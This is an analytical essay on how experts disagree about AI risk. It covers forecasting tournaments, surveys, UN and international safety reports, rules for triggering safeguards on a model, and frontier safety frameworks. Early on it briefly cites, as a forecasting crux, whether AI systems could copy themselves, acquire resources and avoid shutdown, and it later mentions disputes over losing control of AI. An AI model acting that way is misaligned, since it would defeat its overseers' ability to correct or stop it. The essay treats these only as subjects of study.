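The AI experts thought the first outcome was about six times as likely as the superforecasters did, and the second about eight times as likely. The two groups disagreed more about AI than about any other threat, and their views converged very little during the tournament. They had been paid to exchange arguments for months, so it is hard to attribute the gap to one side not having heard the other's case.

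In 2023 the institute tried a smaller format called an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. It brought together 11 people concerned about AI risk and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters, for about eight weeks. Both groups estimated the chance that by 2100 AI would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers.

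| Median forecast | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned group | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptical group | 0.10% | 0.12% |

The participants also looked for cruxes, questions that would have an answer by 2030 and whose answer should change somebody's mind. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Each person estimated the chance of this and how likely they would consider the catastrophe after either answer. These estimates implied that learning the answer would narrow the gap between the two sides by only about one percentage point, or 5%, so people on both sides expected to keep disagreeing after the question was settled.

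The sceptics and the concerned group were much closer on whether AI would cause severe harm over the next thousand years, including great losses of population or very low well-being. The sceptics gave a median of 30% and the concerned group 40%. Much of the dispute seems to have been about how soon AI could cause harm and how extreme that harm could be.

A pooled forecast would give a reader very little information here. If every participant held their group's final median, the average would be 10% and the logarithmic pool 1.7%. The choice of formula would therefore change the result sixfold, and neither number would match any participant's forecast. The institute also picked the participants because they disagreed, so their even split doesn't show how common each view is among experts.

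### Voting on whether AGI has arrived

Both exercises took place before most of today's AI systems existed. Since 2025 the institute has put questions to a standing group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, so that it can compare forecasts over time. In results published in June 2026, the panel's experts gave a median chance of 80% that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive before 2100. Assuming it does, their median date was 2050, and a group of superforecasters gave 2047. Someone who gave exactly the experts' two answers would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at only 40%, because half of the 80% falls after that year, so a headline of "AGI by 2050" would overstate the forecast.

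The question sets a demanding standard for AGI, under which AI must outperform nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. AI counts as having met this standard if most of the panel's members agree that it has, so 51 members out of 100 would be enough even if the other 49 disagreed.

Forecasters therefore have to predict their colleagues' opinions as well as the technology. Two of them might expect the same machines in 2040 but give different dates because one thinks the panel will be slow to call them AGI. The answer could also change if the institute replaced some of the members. There is still a reasonable case for the rule, since no instrument measures AGI and a vote at least produces a clear result without relying on a single judge. The rule resembles the 1997 seismic committee's approach of asking what the informed community thinks. The institute could keep most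 of the lost information by publishing the share of members who say yes each year. Readers could then distinguish a gradual shift, such as a rise from 20% to 60% over ten years, from a sudden jump between two surveys.

### 272 experts and the average catastrophe

MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used the Delphi method to survey 272 experts, including academics, government policymakers, staff of the British and Korean AI safety institutes, and risk managers at banks and other large companies. The experts considered 24 risks, from loss of privacy to AI-assisted weapons. For each risk, they assigned a probability to each of five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for 2025 to 2030.

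The experts estimated the probability of catastrophe from each of 24 AI risks in two possible futures. In the first, "business as usual", governments and companies add no new measures against AI risks, and the experts' mean estimate was at least 10% for 18 of the risks. In the second, governments and companies take pragmatic, cost-effective measures. The mean estimate was then above 5% for all 24 risks and stayed above 10% for five: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the centralisation of power.

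These are averages, and the written summary gives no figure for how widely the individual answers varied. A mean of 10% could come from a panel whose members all say 10%, or from one where nine members in ten say 1% and the tenth says 91%. The difference matters because the researchers argue that most risk frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years as intolerable and require action. The second panel's mean would meet that threshold even though its median is 1%.

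The researchers also chart probability distributions over the five levels of harm. If these distributions combine the whole panel's answers, readers can't tell disagreement among the experts from each expert's own uncertainty. A chart of each expert's probability of catastrophe would show how much they disagreed.

The study does report how much the experts agreed when they rated how vulnerable 14 sectors of the economy were to each risk. They agreed most about sectors at the extremes, such as national security at the high end and accommodation and food services at the low end, and less about those in between. Some of the agreement at the top may come from the scale. If the median rating is 5 out of 5, at least half the panel must have chosen 5, whereas the median can be 3 even when the panel is split between 1 and 5. The researchers attribute the disagreement in the middle to uncertainty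 about how AI adoption will affect these sectors. They may be right, but uncertainty alone need not produce disagreement, since experts who were unsure could all have chosen 3.

Some of the clearest differences are in the experts' comments. According to the summary, the developers of general-purpose AI, governments, regulators and standards bodies are primarily responsible for dealing with AI risks. One expert wrote that it was hard to exaggerate how much more responsible the "upstream" actors were, and compared them to social media platforms. Another thought governments and regulators had extreme responsibility, "even more than private companies". Both agree with the joint finding but would probably give different advice about whom to press first.

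Experts could also interpret "catastrophe" differently, because the definition includes more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion of damage, and harms without a price, such as the collapse of democratic norms. An expert who expects a very costly cyberattack and one who expects a pandemic could both answer 15% while disagreeing about which catastrophe is likely. The results also don't contradict the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament, who gave AI a 2.1% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100, because that question required the deaths of at least a tenth of humanity, or roughly 800 million people.

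### What economists disagree about

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) went further and tried to find the source of their respondents' disagreement. They asked for forecasts of American growth, productivity, employment and inequality in 2030 and 2050. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the same name, 69 economists, 52 experts from AI companies and policy organisations, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public answered between October 2025 and February 2026.

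Karger and colleagues described three ways in which AI might have developed by 2030:

- **Slow:** AI is a capable assistant that can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day.
- **Moderate:** it can do almost all such jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive wherever people can.
- **Rapid:** it surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks, and can compress years of research into months or days.

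Each respondent gave a probability for each scenario, a forecast of the economy under each, and an overall forecast. On average, the economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% probability and the moderate one 47%, which leaves 39% for slow progress.

Two economists can disagree about growth because they expect AI to progress at different speeds, or because they disagree about how a given kind of AI would affect the economy. Their overall forecasts may not show which is the reason. In this invented example, everyone expects growth of 2% a year unless progress is rapid.

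| | Chance of rapid progress | Growth if progress is rapid | Overall forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement about pace: Ana | 10% | 6% | 2.4% |
| Disagreement about pace: Ben | 30% | 6% | 3.2% |
| Disagreement about effects: Carla | 20% | 4% | 2.4% |
| Disagreement about effects: David | 20% | 8% | 3.2% |

Ana and Ben could settle much of their dispute by watching what AI systems can do over the next few years, but Carla and David could still be 4 percentage points apart after seeing those systems reach the rapid scenario.

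The earlier variance formula separates disagreement from each expert's own uncertainty. Karger and colleagues decomposed the disagreement itself, and concluded that experts differ about the long-run economy mostly because they disagree about the effects of highly capable AI, not about the pace of progress. Real experts are therefore more like Carla and David. This finding goes against the economist Tom Cunningham's argument, which Karger and colleagues cite, that disagreement about pace is the main source.

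However, the scenarios describe what AI can do by 2030, while the long-run forecasts are for 2050. Suppose Carla thinks AI will improve little after 2030 and David thinks it will keep improving quickly. They would give different forecasts for 2050 within the same scenario, and the calculation would count this as disagreement about economic effects, even though they disagree about the pace of AI progress. Respondents also had to choose the scenario that fitted best on balance, so two people who chose the same one could imagine AI with rather different abilities. The result is strongest as a finding about progress up to 2030.

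The survey also shows that experts can agree on a main question while disagreeing about one of the scenarios behind it. The economists' overall growth forecasts were fairly close together, with a median of 2.5% a year, but their forecasts under rapid progress were more spread out. Part of the reason is that an overall forecast weights each scenario by its probability. If two economists both give rapid progress a 14% chance, but one expects it to bring 1% growth and the other 7%, their 6-point difference adds only 0.84 points to the gap between their overall forecasts. A government that asked only for the overall forecast would learn little about how unprepared its advisers are for rapid progress, the case that would matter most.

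The 1% and 7% in this example are the ends of the economists' 80% interval for annual growth by 2050 under rapid progress. At 1% a year, an economy grows by 28% in 25 years, and at 7% it becomes more than five times as large. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that this interval is the range in which forecasters think the true result will probably fall. The interval therefore measures their own uncertainty and doesn't show that some of them predict 1% and others 7%.

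The camps also don't match people's professions. Economists, AI experts, superforecasters and the public gave similar chances to moderate or rapid progress, from 55% to 62%, and opinions varied much more within groups than between them. In a table with one median for each group, nearly everyone would appear to agree. In the 2022 tournament, by contrast, group medians did show the split on AI, so a panel can't know in advance which breakdown will be informative.

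The institute published the breakdown of economists' views on policy. Retraining for workers who lose jobs to AI was supported by 71.8% and opposed by 19.9%, with 8.3% unsure. The economists split almost evenly on a universal basic income, with 37.4% in favour and 38.2% against. An average rating alone might have made them seem lukewarm about it. These answers also involve values, so two economists who expect the same fall in employment may still answer differently.

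### The United Nations panel

In 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts to assess AI for governments. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (July 2026) describes a duty under the panel's mandate "to document international scientific consensus and disagreements" without prescribing policy.

The disclaimer at the front states that the contents represent "a broad consensus" among the members and that none of them "is expected to endorse every single point". The members affirm "broad, but not unilateral" agreement, where "unilateral" is presumably a mistake for "unanimous". The United Nations' *Governing AI for Humanity*, by an earlier advisory body, has nearly the same disclaimer, including "unilateral", but uses the phrase "a majority consensus". A majority means more than half the members, but "broad"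 has no defined threshold and could mean 25 members or 39.

The disclaimer covers the whole document, so readers can't tell whether a member objected to a central finding about losing control of AI, a sentence about farming, or nothing at all. The panel has no equivalent of the IPCC's ratings for evidence and agreement, and it doesn't attribute any position to a minority of its members.

The panel does mention disputes among other people. In a passage on deepfakes and elections, for example, it writes that some experts connect recent cases with AI-enabled interference and that others contest this. It doesn't say how many experts take each side or what evidence would change their minds.

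Such a report can reduce a detailed finding about disagreement to a brief mention, as the panel's did with the economists' survey. The panel first notes that economic forecasts differ by an order of magnitude. One puts AI's total contribution to productivity over ten years at under 1%, others put GDP 5 to 7% higher after a decade, and in one scenario of full automation output rises roughly tenfold while wages fall sharply. The panel then uses the survey's median, roughly 1.2% a year by 2030, as an anchor. It reports the finding about what divides the experts only in a footnote.

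The main text wrongly presents the 1.2% as AI's contribution to productivity growth. Karger and colleagues asked for total productivity growth, which includes every other cause. The footnote is also wrong to say that the debate is about how labour markets absorb AI, "not whether AI advances". The survey covered growth, productivity and wealth as well as jobs, and the economists did not take fast progress for granted, since they gave the slow scenario 39%. The decomposition shows that their disagreement about the pace of AI explains little of their disagreement about the economy, but not that they are sure of the pace.

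### Gaps, disputes and countries

The panel ends with a list, titled "Evidence gaps", of subjects on which it "cannot yet draw confident scientific conclusions". It gives various reasons for this, not only the thin evidence that the title suggests.

| Subject | Reason the panel gives | What the reason suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity of whole economies | Forecasts diverge because they rest on different assumptions about adoption and new tasks | Mainly disagreement |
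| Environmental effects | There is no standard measurement and reporting across the life of AI systems | Thin evidence |
| Laws, codes and other governance instruments | There is little evidence of how well they work in practice | Thin evidence |
| Chemical and biological misuse by non-state actors | AI is lowering the expertise required, but the extent of the risk is poorly understood | Could be either |

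Governments could help with the environmental question by requiring data centres to report their energy and water use in a standard form. More data would do little to resolve disagreement between forecasters who assume different rates of adoption. They would have to find out which assumption fits what companies actually do. The IPCC's regional maps use stripes and grey to show much the same distinction between disagreement and missing data, and the panel could do the same without settling any of the disputes.

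The panel presents one scientific dispute as a difference between countries. It reports that employment of American workers aged 22 to 25 in jobs exposed to AI fell by roughly 15% relative to others, while Danish data show almost no effect, and it calls this evidence that the same technology can have different results under different institutions. But Karger and colleagues, reviewing the same research, explain that the Danish study did find similar declines among young workers. Those declines were not closely linked to whether a firm had adopted AI, so something else may have caused them, perhaps in America too.

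A minister who read the UN report might reasonably ask what Danish labour law does to protect young workers. The report does not raise the question of whether AI caused the American decline at all, which a minister who read Karger and colleagues might reasonably ask first.

### The charge of a smoothed consensus

In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, published a week after the report, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) accused the panel of presenting a "smoothed" consensus despite its mandate. They are researchers at Umeå University in Sweden, and Dignum served on the advisory body that recommended creating the panel. The researchers argue that forty experts from different disciplines and regions are bound to disagree, and that an independent panel is valuable because it makes contested views visible.

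They propose that the panel publish records of its deliberations and its method for reaching conclusions, including what counts as consensus and how it handles minority positions. Where there is no consensus, they want the panel to set out the competing views and the basis for each, with calibrated language for the strength of the evidence. Their other proposals concern members' financial interests and the panel's separation from its funders and from the UN office that houses its secretariat.

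The criticism rests on an inference, because Tucker and colleagues don't identify a finding that any member rejected. Forty experts could sincerely agree on statements as general as many of the panel's. Tucker and colleagues also misquote the disclaimer as "no member endorses every point", which would mean that every member rejected something. The actual wording leaves open whether anyone dissented. But this helps the panel only a little, because its mandate was to tell readers whether the members agreed, and readers can't check whether they did.

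They also question the choice of subjects. The report emphasizes the most advanced AI and catastrophic risk over the everyday harms of existing systems. They say this emphasis matches the research interests of some prominent members. They don't doubt those members' integrity, but they object that outsiders can't tell whether the panel judged these subjects more important or whether the emphasis results from who was on it. Experts can disagree about what deserves attention even when they agree on every fact, and a tally of votes on individual findings wouldn't show this.

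The panel's short schedule may partly justify how its report handles dissent. The members first met in March 2026 and had about three months, in which they held one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. They call the report preliminary and a foundation for wider consultation. Recording dissent properly takes time, since somebody has to establish that two members hold incompatible views and haven't just read a sentence differently. The panel may reasonably have preferred to deliver something to governments before their meeting in Geneva on 6 and 7 July.

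Still, a shortage of time is a better excuse for leaving out the reasons for disagreement than for leaving out the numbers, since the members could have answered a dozen questions by secret ballot in an afternoon. Early disclosure is also more valuable if the panel is right about the "evidence dilemma", in which governments need evidence to act but may get it too late. They would then often have to decide while experts still disagree, and it would help them to know how the experts are divided.

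The United Nations (2026) announced the report without telling journalists that the members had agreed only broadly. Its press release described a "shared scientific foundation" and quoted an under-secretary-general who called the realities the report describes "independently verified, and impossible to set aside".

### The International AI Safety Report

Governments already had another scientific assessment of AI, the International AI Safety Report, which grew out of the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in England. It covers only general-purpose AI and concentrates on risks. Its procedures let the people involved have their dissent noted.

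The 2025 edition describes how experts disagree about the chance that people will lose control of AI within several years. Some think this implausible, some think it likely, and others think it only modestly likely but serious enough to deserve attention. The edition also notes broad agreement that the AI of the time could not pose this risk. This description is more useful than a "low confidence" rating, which would not show readers what the positions are or where the experts agree.

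The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) also describes disagreement among economists about how large AI's effects on jobs will be. Some expect new jobs to make up for those lost, while others expect lower employment and wages.

These passages are closer to a split verdict than anything in the UN report's disclaimer, but they don't give the number of experts on each side. "Some experts" could be 3% of the field or 60%, and a reader is likely to assume a number that suits her. Both passages also describe opinion in the field at large rather than dissent among the report's own contributors, who might be more or less united than the field.

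The two assessments aren't independent either. Yoshua Bengio, the first author of the safety report, also co-chairs the UN panel, and the panel cites the safety report several times, including for the evidence dilemma. This isn't improper, since few people know the subject as well as he does. But if both documents reach the same conclusion, a government should not count that as agreement between two separate groups.

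Either body could collect the missing numbers with little effort. The organisers of the safety report could ask its contributors which of the three positions on loss of control they hold, and print the totals next to the text. The UN panel could poll its 40 members in the same way before its first comprehensive report, due in 2027.

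## Rules for acting at a threshold when assessors disagree

A scientific report can describe several positions on an AI risk without settling on one, but a developer has to decide whether to put extra safeguards on a model. *Rational decision making in medicine* describes a threshold as the link between evidence, which comes in degrees, and a choice to act or not. But a panel can report "above the threshold", "below the threshold" or "experts disagree", so the developer also needs a rule for the last case.

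Suppose ten assessors estimate the chance that a new model will cause severe harm if the developer releases it without safeguards. After hearing one another's reasons, nine say 1% and one says 50%. The developer's policy requires safeguards if the chance is above 5%. The mean is 5.9%, but the median is 1% and averaging the log odds gives about 1.6%, so whoever chooses how to combine the estimates decides whether the model gets safeguards.

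### Deriving the threshold from costs

Palmer and Richardson (2014), in *Decisions, decisions…!*, derive a threshold for users of weather forecasts. Someone can pay a cost *C* for protection, or go without it and lose *L* if the bad event happens. If the event has probability *p*, going without protection costs *pL* on average. Protection is worth buying when *pL* is greater than *C*, which means:

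*p* > *C* / *L*

If the safeguards cost $50 million and would prevent a loss of $1 billion, the threshold is 5%. The loss can include human suffering if someone is willing to assign it a dollar value.

Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues (2024), in *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making*, write the same threshold as 1 / (1 + *r*), where *r* is the extra cost of wrongly doing nothing divided by the extra cost of acting needlessly. In the example these costs are $950 million and $50 million, so *r* is 19. The formula can also be used to calculate *r* from a threshold. A developer that adopts a 5% threshold has accepted, perhaps without noticing, that missing a real danger is 19 times as bad as adding needless safeguards.

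Assessors can also disagree about the size of the loss. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, note that experts often don't agree on how severe theoretical threats would be. Suppose all ten assessors put the chance of harm at 1%, but nine expect it to cost $1 billion and one expects $50 billion. The average expected loss is then $59 million, which justifies the safeguards. A developer that only compares probabilities with the 5% threshold would miss this disagreement.

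In the original example, the assessors agree on the loss but not on the probability. If the developer gives the dissenter's estimate of 50% a weight of *w* and the others' estimate of 1% the remaining weight, the combined probability is 0.01 + 0.49*w*. This is above the 5% threshold when *w* is more than about 8%, so the decision depends on whether the dissenter deserves that much weight. Taking the mean gives her 10%, which is enough to cross the threshold, while taking the median gives her no weight.

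### How the rules treat the same ten answers

| Rule | Result | Safeguards? |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 5.9% | Yes |
| Median | 1% | No |
| Average of log odds | 1.6% | No |
| Majority vote | One of ten is above 5% | No |
| Any single assessor | One of ten is above 5% | Yes |
| 90th percentile | 1%, 5.9% or 45% | Depends on the formula |
| Worst case | 50% | Yes |
| Escalation | Further review | Interim default applies |

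The mean is the right choice if each assessor is equally likely to have the correct estimate. But the mean depends on who is on the panel. Adding three more assessors who say 1% would lower it to 4.8%, and the model would no longer need safeguards.

The median protects the decision from one careless or extreme answer, but it would still be 1% if the dissenter had said 99%. Averaging the log odds gives her estimate some weight, though she would have to say more than 99.999% to move the result above 5%. Both rules make sense if a lone high estimate is usually a mistake, but they fail when one assessor has noticed something the others missed.

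A majority vote usually gives the same answer as the median, but an even split needs a tie-break. If five assessors say 1% and five say 50%, the median is 25.5%, yet there is no majority for safeguards. Like percentage agreement, a vote also ignores how far apart the estimates are. If six assessors say 4% and four say 90%, the majority is against safeguards, although the mean is 38%.

A developer that uses a high percentile of the panel's estimates can decide in advance how large a minority should be able to trigger safeguards. On a panel of 100, the 90th percentile is above 5% once somewhat more than ten members give estimates above 5%. On a panel of ten, common formulas for the 90th percentile can give 1%, 5.9% and 45% for the same set of answers, so the policy would have to specify which formula to use.

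### One assessor is enough

A developer that fears missing a danger could require safeguards whenever any assessor's estimate is above 5%. This rule assumes that assessors rarely raise false alarms. If ten independent assessors each wrongly put a safe model above the threshold 5% of the time, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, describe how a group acts too often when any member can act alone, because the most optimistic member decides. This happens even if everyone means well and nobody is biased. They show that when any member can veto, the group acts too rarely, because the most pessimistic member decides. In both cases, a larger panel makes the problem worse.

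But requiring more votes also makes real dangers easier to miss. The table adds a hypothetical danger that each assessor has only a 20% chance of recognising.

| Assessors needed | False alarm on a safe model | Danger recognised |
|---|---|---|
| One | 40% | 89% |
| Two | 9% | 62% |
| Three | 1% | 32% |
| Six (a majority) | Almost 0% | 0.6% |

A majority of assessors would almost never recognise this danger. The best number of assessors to require before triggering safeguards depends on how common dangerous models are. With the costs above, if one model in ten would cause the $1 billion loss, the developer does best on average by requiring just one assessor. If only one in 100 would, it does best by requiring three.

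These figures assume independent errors, but assessors who have read the same test results tend to make the same mistakes. If they always erred together, any of these rules would produce false alarms on 5% of safe models, but a second opinion would add nothing.

### The worst case over a credal set

Gilboa and Schmeidler gave the worst-case rule a mathematical basis in 1989. They proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain conditions will act as though she held a credal set, calculated each option's expected value under every probability in it, and chose the option whose lowest expected value was highest. One of these conditions, uncertainty aversion, requires that if she likes two uncertain options equally, she likes a mixture of them at least as much as either.

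Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2010), in *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model*, connect this rule to disagreement. When one option is at least as good as another under every probability in the set, a decision-maker can convince others that she is right to choose it. Otherwise she still has to choose, and they show that she will follow the worst-case rule if she also accepts a condition they call Caution, which is to prefer a sure outcome to an uncertain one unless every probability favours the uncertain one. They admit that Caution is demanding, and mention the common objection that judging an option only by its worst case is unreasonable. A less extreme version of the rule uses a smaller set of probabilities, but then somebody has to decide whether to include the dissenter's 50%.

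If the cost of the safeguards is certain and they remove the whole risk, the worst-case rule gives the same result as requiring safeguards whenever any single assessor would. The two rules can differ when the safeguards carry risks of their own. Suppose another assessor believes that restricting the model would keep it from people who defend computer networks, at an expected cost of $600 million. The worst case is then $600 million with safeguards and $500 million without them, so this cautious rule favours releasing the model without safeguards.

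Following the most pessimistic expert can also lead a developer to make a plan and then abandon it. In *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality*, Bastianello, Faro and Santos (2020) study groups that follow their experts' advice when it is unanimous and the most pessimistic expert when it isn't. They show that such a group may regret its choice when it expects new information. Suppose a developer is waiting for a test of its model. If the model fails, repairs will cost $200 million. If it passes, the developer can release it with or without the $50 million safeguards, and harm would again cost $1 billion.

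| | Chance of passing | Chance of harm after a pass | Expected cost without safeguards | Expected cost with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First assessor | 50% | 1% | $105 million | $125 million |
| Second assessor | 90% | 10% | $110 million | $65 million |

Before the test, the worst case is $110 million without safeguards and $125 million with them, so the developer plans not to use them. Once the model passes, only the chance of harm matters. The worst case is now $100 million without safeguards and $50 million with them, so the developer reverses its plan even though the test went well.

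Bastianello and colleagues solve this by adding imaginary experts, who combine one real expert's forecast of the news with another's opinion once the news arrives. Here, one imaginary expert would expect a 50% chance of passing and a 10% chance of harm after a pass. That raises the worst case without safeguards to $150 million, so the developer would plan to use safeguards from the start. The plan is consistent, but it depends on an opinion that no assessor holds.

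### Should disagreement count as crossing the threshold?

A supporter of precaution might prefer a simpler policy that treats any serious disagreement as a crossing of the threshold. They could argue that missing a danger is much worse than adding needless safeguards, that a warning that survives discussion is evidence of danger, and that the developer can tolerate a delay.

A threshold derived from the costs of the two mistakes already accounts for the difference between them. If the mistakes were equally bad, the threshold would be 50%. It is 5% because one is 19 times as bad as the other. A developer that also gives extra weight to the highest estimate counts the same reason twice. If the possible loss is really $10 billion, the developer should lower the threshold to 0.5%. All ten assessors' estimates would then be above it, and their disagreement would no longer affect the decision.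 The cost-based argument for giving the highest estimate extra weight is stronger when the developer chose 5% as a round number or left out harm to other people.

Dissent can carry information. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) points out that nobody can learn about a novel risk by trial and error, and recommends listening when people with relevant expertise give a warning. But the dissenter's estimate justifies adding safeguards only if it gets more than 8% of the weight. Her nine colleagues evidently give it at most 2% each, since even a 2% chance that her 50% is correct would put the overall risk at 1% or more. A developer that adds safeguards on her word therefore has to trust her at least four times as much as they do.

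A developer can have good reasons to side with one assessor over nine others. She may be the only one who ran a particular test, the nine may all work for the team that built the model, or she may have a record of correct warnings. If she is only more pessimistic in general, the developer has less reason to overrule nine people who have heard her case.

The developer could check how well a rule worked in similar past cases, but overall accuracy is a poor guide. Suppose assessors agreed on 96 of 100 past models, and the median led to the right decision on all 96 and on two of the four disputed ones. The median would be 98% accurate overall but right only half the time when assessors disagreed. *When accuracy hides risk* (2026) finds a related problem in judging surgical videos. Under its assumptions, a rule that recognises as many adequate views as possible at a fixed rate of wrong confirmations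 also confirms disputed views, those just short of enough expert votes, as often as any rule with that rate can.

Whether a delay is acceptable depends on the model. A two-week wait may do little harm, but a restriction that lasts until ten people agree could be permanent. Needless safeguards cost the developer money and can also block doctors or security researchers from useful work. If one objection is always enough to trigger safeguards, the developer might add them to so many harmless models that its staff stop taking warnings seriously.

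They would be wrong to conclude from the harmless models alone that the warnings were bad. When the chance of harm is exactly 6%, safeguards are justified at a 5% threshold, but 94 in 100 such models would have caused no harm even without safeguards. The safeguards may also prevent the harm that would have proved an assessor right. It can therefore take a long time to find out whether a dissenter's 8% is justified.

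### Incentives to dissent or conform

Assessors who know the rule may change their answers to influence the decision. Suppose the dissenter believes the probability is 20%. With nine others at 1%, the mean is 2.9% and the model gets no safeguards. She can change the decision by saying anything above 41%, and she may feel justified because even 20% is well above the 5% threshold. If she says 50% and the others respond by saying 0% instead of 1%, the mean is exactly 5%, which is not above the threshold. The developer would then see a wider disagreement than exists.

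No single assessor can move the median much, so assessors have little reason to exaggerate. But a lone dissenter also has little reason to spend weeks preparing an argument that won't change the result, and the majority has little reason to answer it.

If one assessor is enough to trigger safeguards, assessors have no need to exaggerate, but a dissenter becomes personally responsible for a $50 million cost. Managers may press her to accept 4%, or leave her off the next panel. *Big Bang, Low Bar* warns that those with interests at stake have a reason to discredit people who bring bad news. It compares good institutions to a hospital whose managers cannot overrule consultants on critical care. A developer could let an outside body choose the assessors and protect them from dismissal. That body could also be biased, since someone who wants safeguards on every model only has to appoint one reliable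 pessimist.

Even an honest assessor under no pressure may hold back. Bostrom and colleagues advise people who can act alone to consider the case in which their decision matters. If one alarm is enough, hers makes a difference only when nobody else has raised one. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* works through a model with two equally likely possibilities, in which each of *n* people receives a private signal that is correct with probability *q*. If everyone else received the opposite signal, the chance that one person's signal is correct is:

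1 / (1 + (*q* / (1 − *q*))ⁿ⁻²)

With ten assessors and signals that are right 60% of the time, an assessor whose own signal pointed to danger would put the probability of danger at 3.8%, below 5%, if she assumed that the other nine had seen no signs of danger. But if they all reason this way, several may have seen signs of danger and said nothing, so their silence is no longer good evidence that the model is safe.

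Bostrom and colleagues summarise one solution as "comply in action, defy in thought". On a panel, this means assessors report what they believe and accept the decision produced by a rule fixed in advance. They then don't need to hold back their views for the group's sake, though they may still be tempted to exaggerate them. The solution also doesn't settle when someone should break the rule. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most people with access to them presumably opposed a leak. They accept that deferring to the group can suppress valuable dissent. Publishing minority opinions at least gives dissenting assessors another way to be heard.

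### Escalation and the interim default

Doctors can often order more tests before deciding whether to treat a patient. *Correlation of clinical decision-making with probability of disease* describes a 1980 model with two thresholds for that probability. A doctor does nothing below the lower threshold, orders more tests between the two, and treats the patient above the higher one.

Suppose a review would show whether 1% or 50% is correct, and costs $5 million, including temporary safeguards while it lasts. If the assessors are weighted equally, releasing the model without safeguards costs $59 million on average, and permanent safeguards cost $50 million. The review has a 90% chance of showing that the developer can go without permanent safeguards, at an expected loss of $10 million, and a 10% chance of showing that it needs to spend $50 million on them. The average cost, including the review,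 is $19 million.

By the same calculation, a review has the lowest expected loss for any combined probability between about 1.5% and 44%. The mean falls in this range, and the 1.6% from the log odds is just inside it, so two rules that gave opposite answers now both favor a review. The median would still lead the developer to release the model at once. The range would be narrower if the review were slower or could give the wrong answer.

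*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) supports a similar use of thresholds. It describes unreliable risk estimates as the strongest reason not to base a strict decision on a risk threshold alone. Crossing the threshold could instead trigger in-depth evaluations, possibly by outsiders, or give someone else the right to veto the release.

Escalation can become a way to avoid deciding. The developer has a reason to let the review drag on if the model stays on sale without safeguards in the meantime, as do opponents of the release if safeguards stay in place. The policy therefore needs an interim default, a deadline and a rule for what happens if the assessors are still split nine to one. The default matters most when the developer plans to publish the model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run it. The developer cannot take them back once they are published, so only withholding them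 keeps the decision open until the review ends.

### When low confidence and disagreement call for different actions

Another panel might have ten members who all say 5.9% but with low confidence, because each thinks there is a 90% chance that the true figure is 1% and a 10% chance that it is 50%. A developer that trusts all its assessors equally faces the same costs as before, and a review is again the best choice. Disagreement doesn't by itself justify more caution than shared doubt does when the combined probability is the same.

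All ten members of the doubtful panel would want the review. Nobody on the divided panel would, because each side expects the review to confirm its own estimate. The nine at 1% think it would waste $5 million, and the dissenter at 50% would rather add permanent safeguards now. Only the developer, who doesn't know which side is right, has a reason to pay for it. A panel that controls escalation could therefore fail to order a review when it is most divided, so someone outside the panel should be able to order one.

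An unsure panel can usually run the review itself, because its members have no position to defend. But a divided panel needs a test whose results both sides agree in advance to accept, and preferably someone else to run it. Appointing more assessors from the same background would probably produce another split.

Low confidence can justify a review even when every assessor's estimate is below the threshold. Suppose all ten assessors put the risk at 1% because they see a 2% chance that it is 50% and a 98% chance that it is zero. The $5 million review would reduce the average cost from $10 million to $6 million. But if the 1% is as well established as the 50% chance that a fair coin lands heads, and no test can tell which models will cause harm, the review would be a waste of money.

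## How frontier AI safety frameworks treat disputed assessments

The largest AI developers publish frontier safety frameworks, policies that tie safeguards to what their most capable models can do. The frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind describe how the company tests a model and who approves its release, but they contain much less about what happens when the assessors disagree. A framework is the natural place for a rule on such disagreements, with a deadline for resolving them and a default that applies until then.

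### From evaluation to safeguards

A framework sets a capability threshold for each kind of harm it covers, such as a biological attack. The developer tests each new model, and its experts judge from the results whether the model has reached a threshold. If it has, the developer needs stronger safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests or better protection against theft of the model.

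OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical, for each kind of harm. OpenAI says a High model could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while a Critical one could open unprecedented ones. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development.

Tests seldom measure a threshold directly. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), for example, sets one threshold at AI that can replace the scarce experts needed to develop a new chemical or biological weapon. Nobody can safely test this by having a model help develop such a weapon, so assessors have to infer whether a model has reached the threshold from written questions, simulated tasks and trials with volunteers. Two assessors can accept the same scores and still disagree about how much laboratory experience the model makes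 unnecessary.

Google DeepMind also uses alert thresholds, which it sets below the dangerous level to give itself time to prepare. Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) describe in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* how Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks. Google had not concluded that the model had reached the dangerous level. An early alert can make some disagreements harmless. Suppose the dangerous level is a score of 100 and the alert is at 60. If one assessor scores a model at 70 and another at 110, they disagree about whether it is dangerous, but they agree that the company should start preparing.

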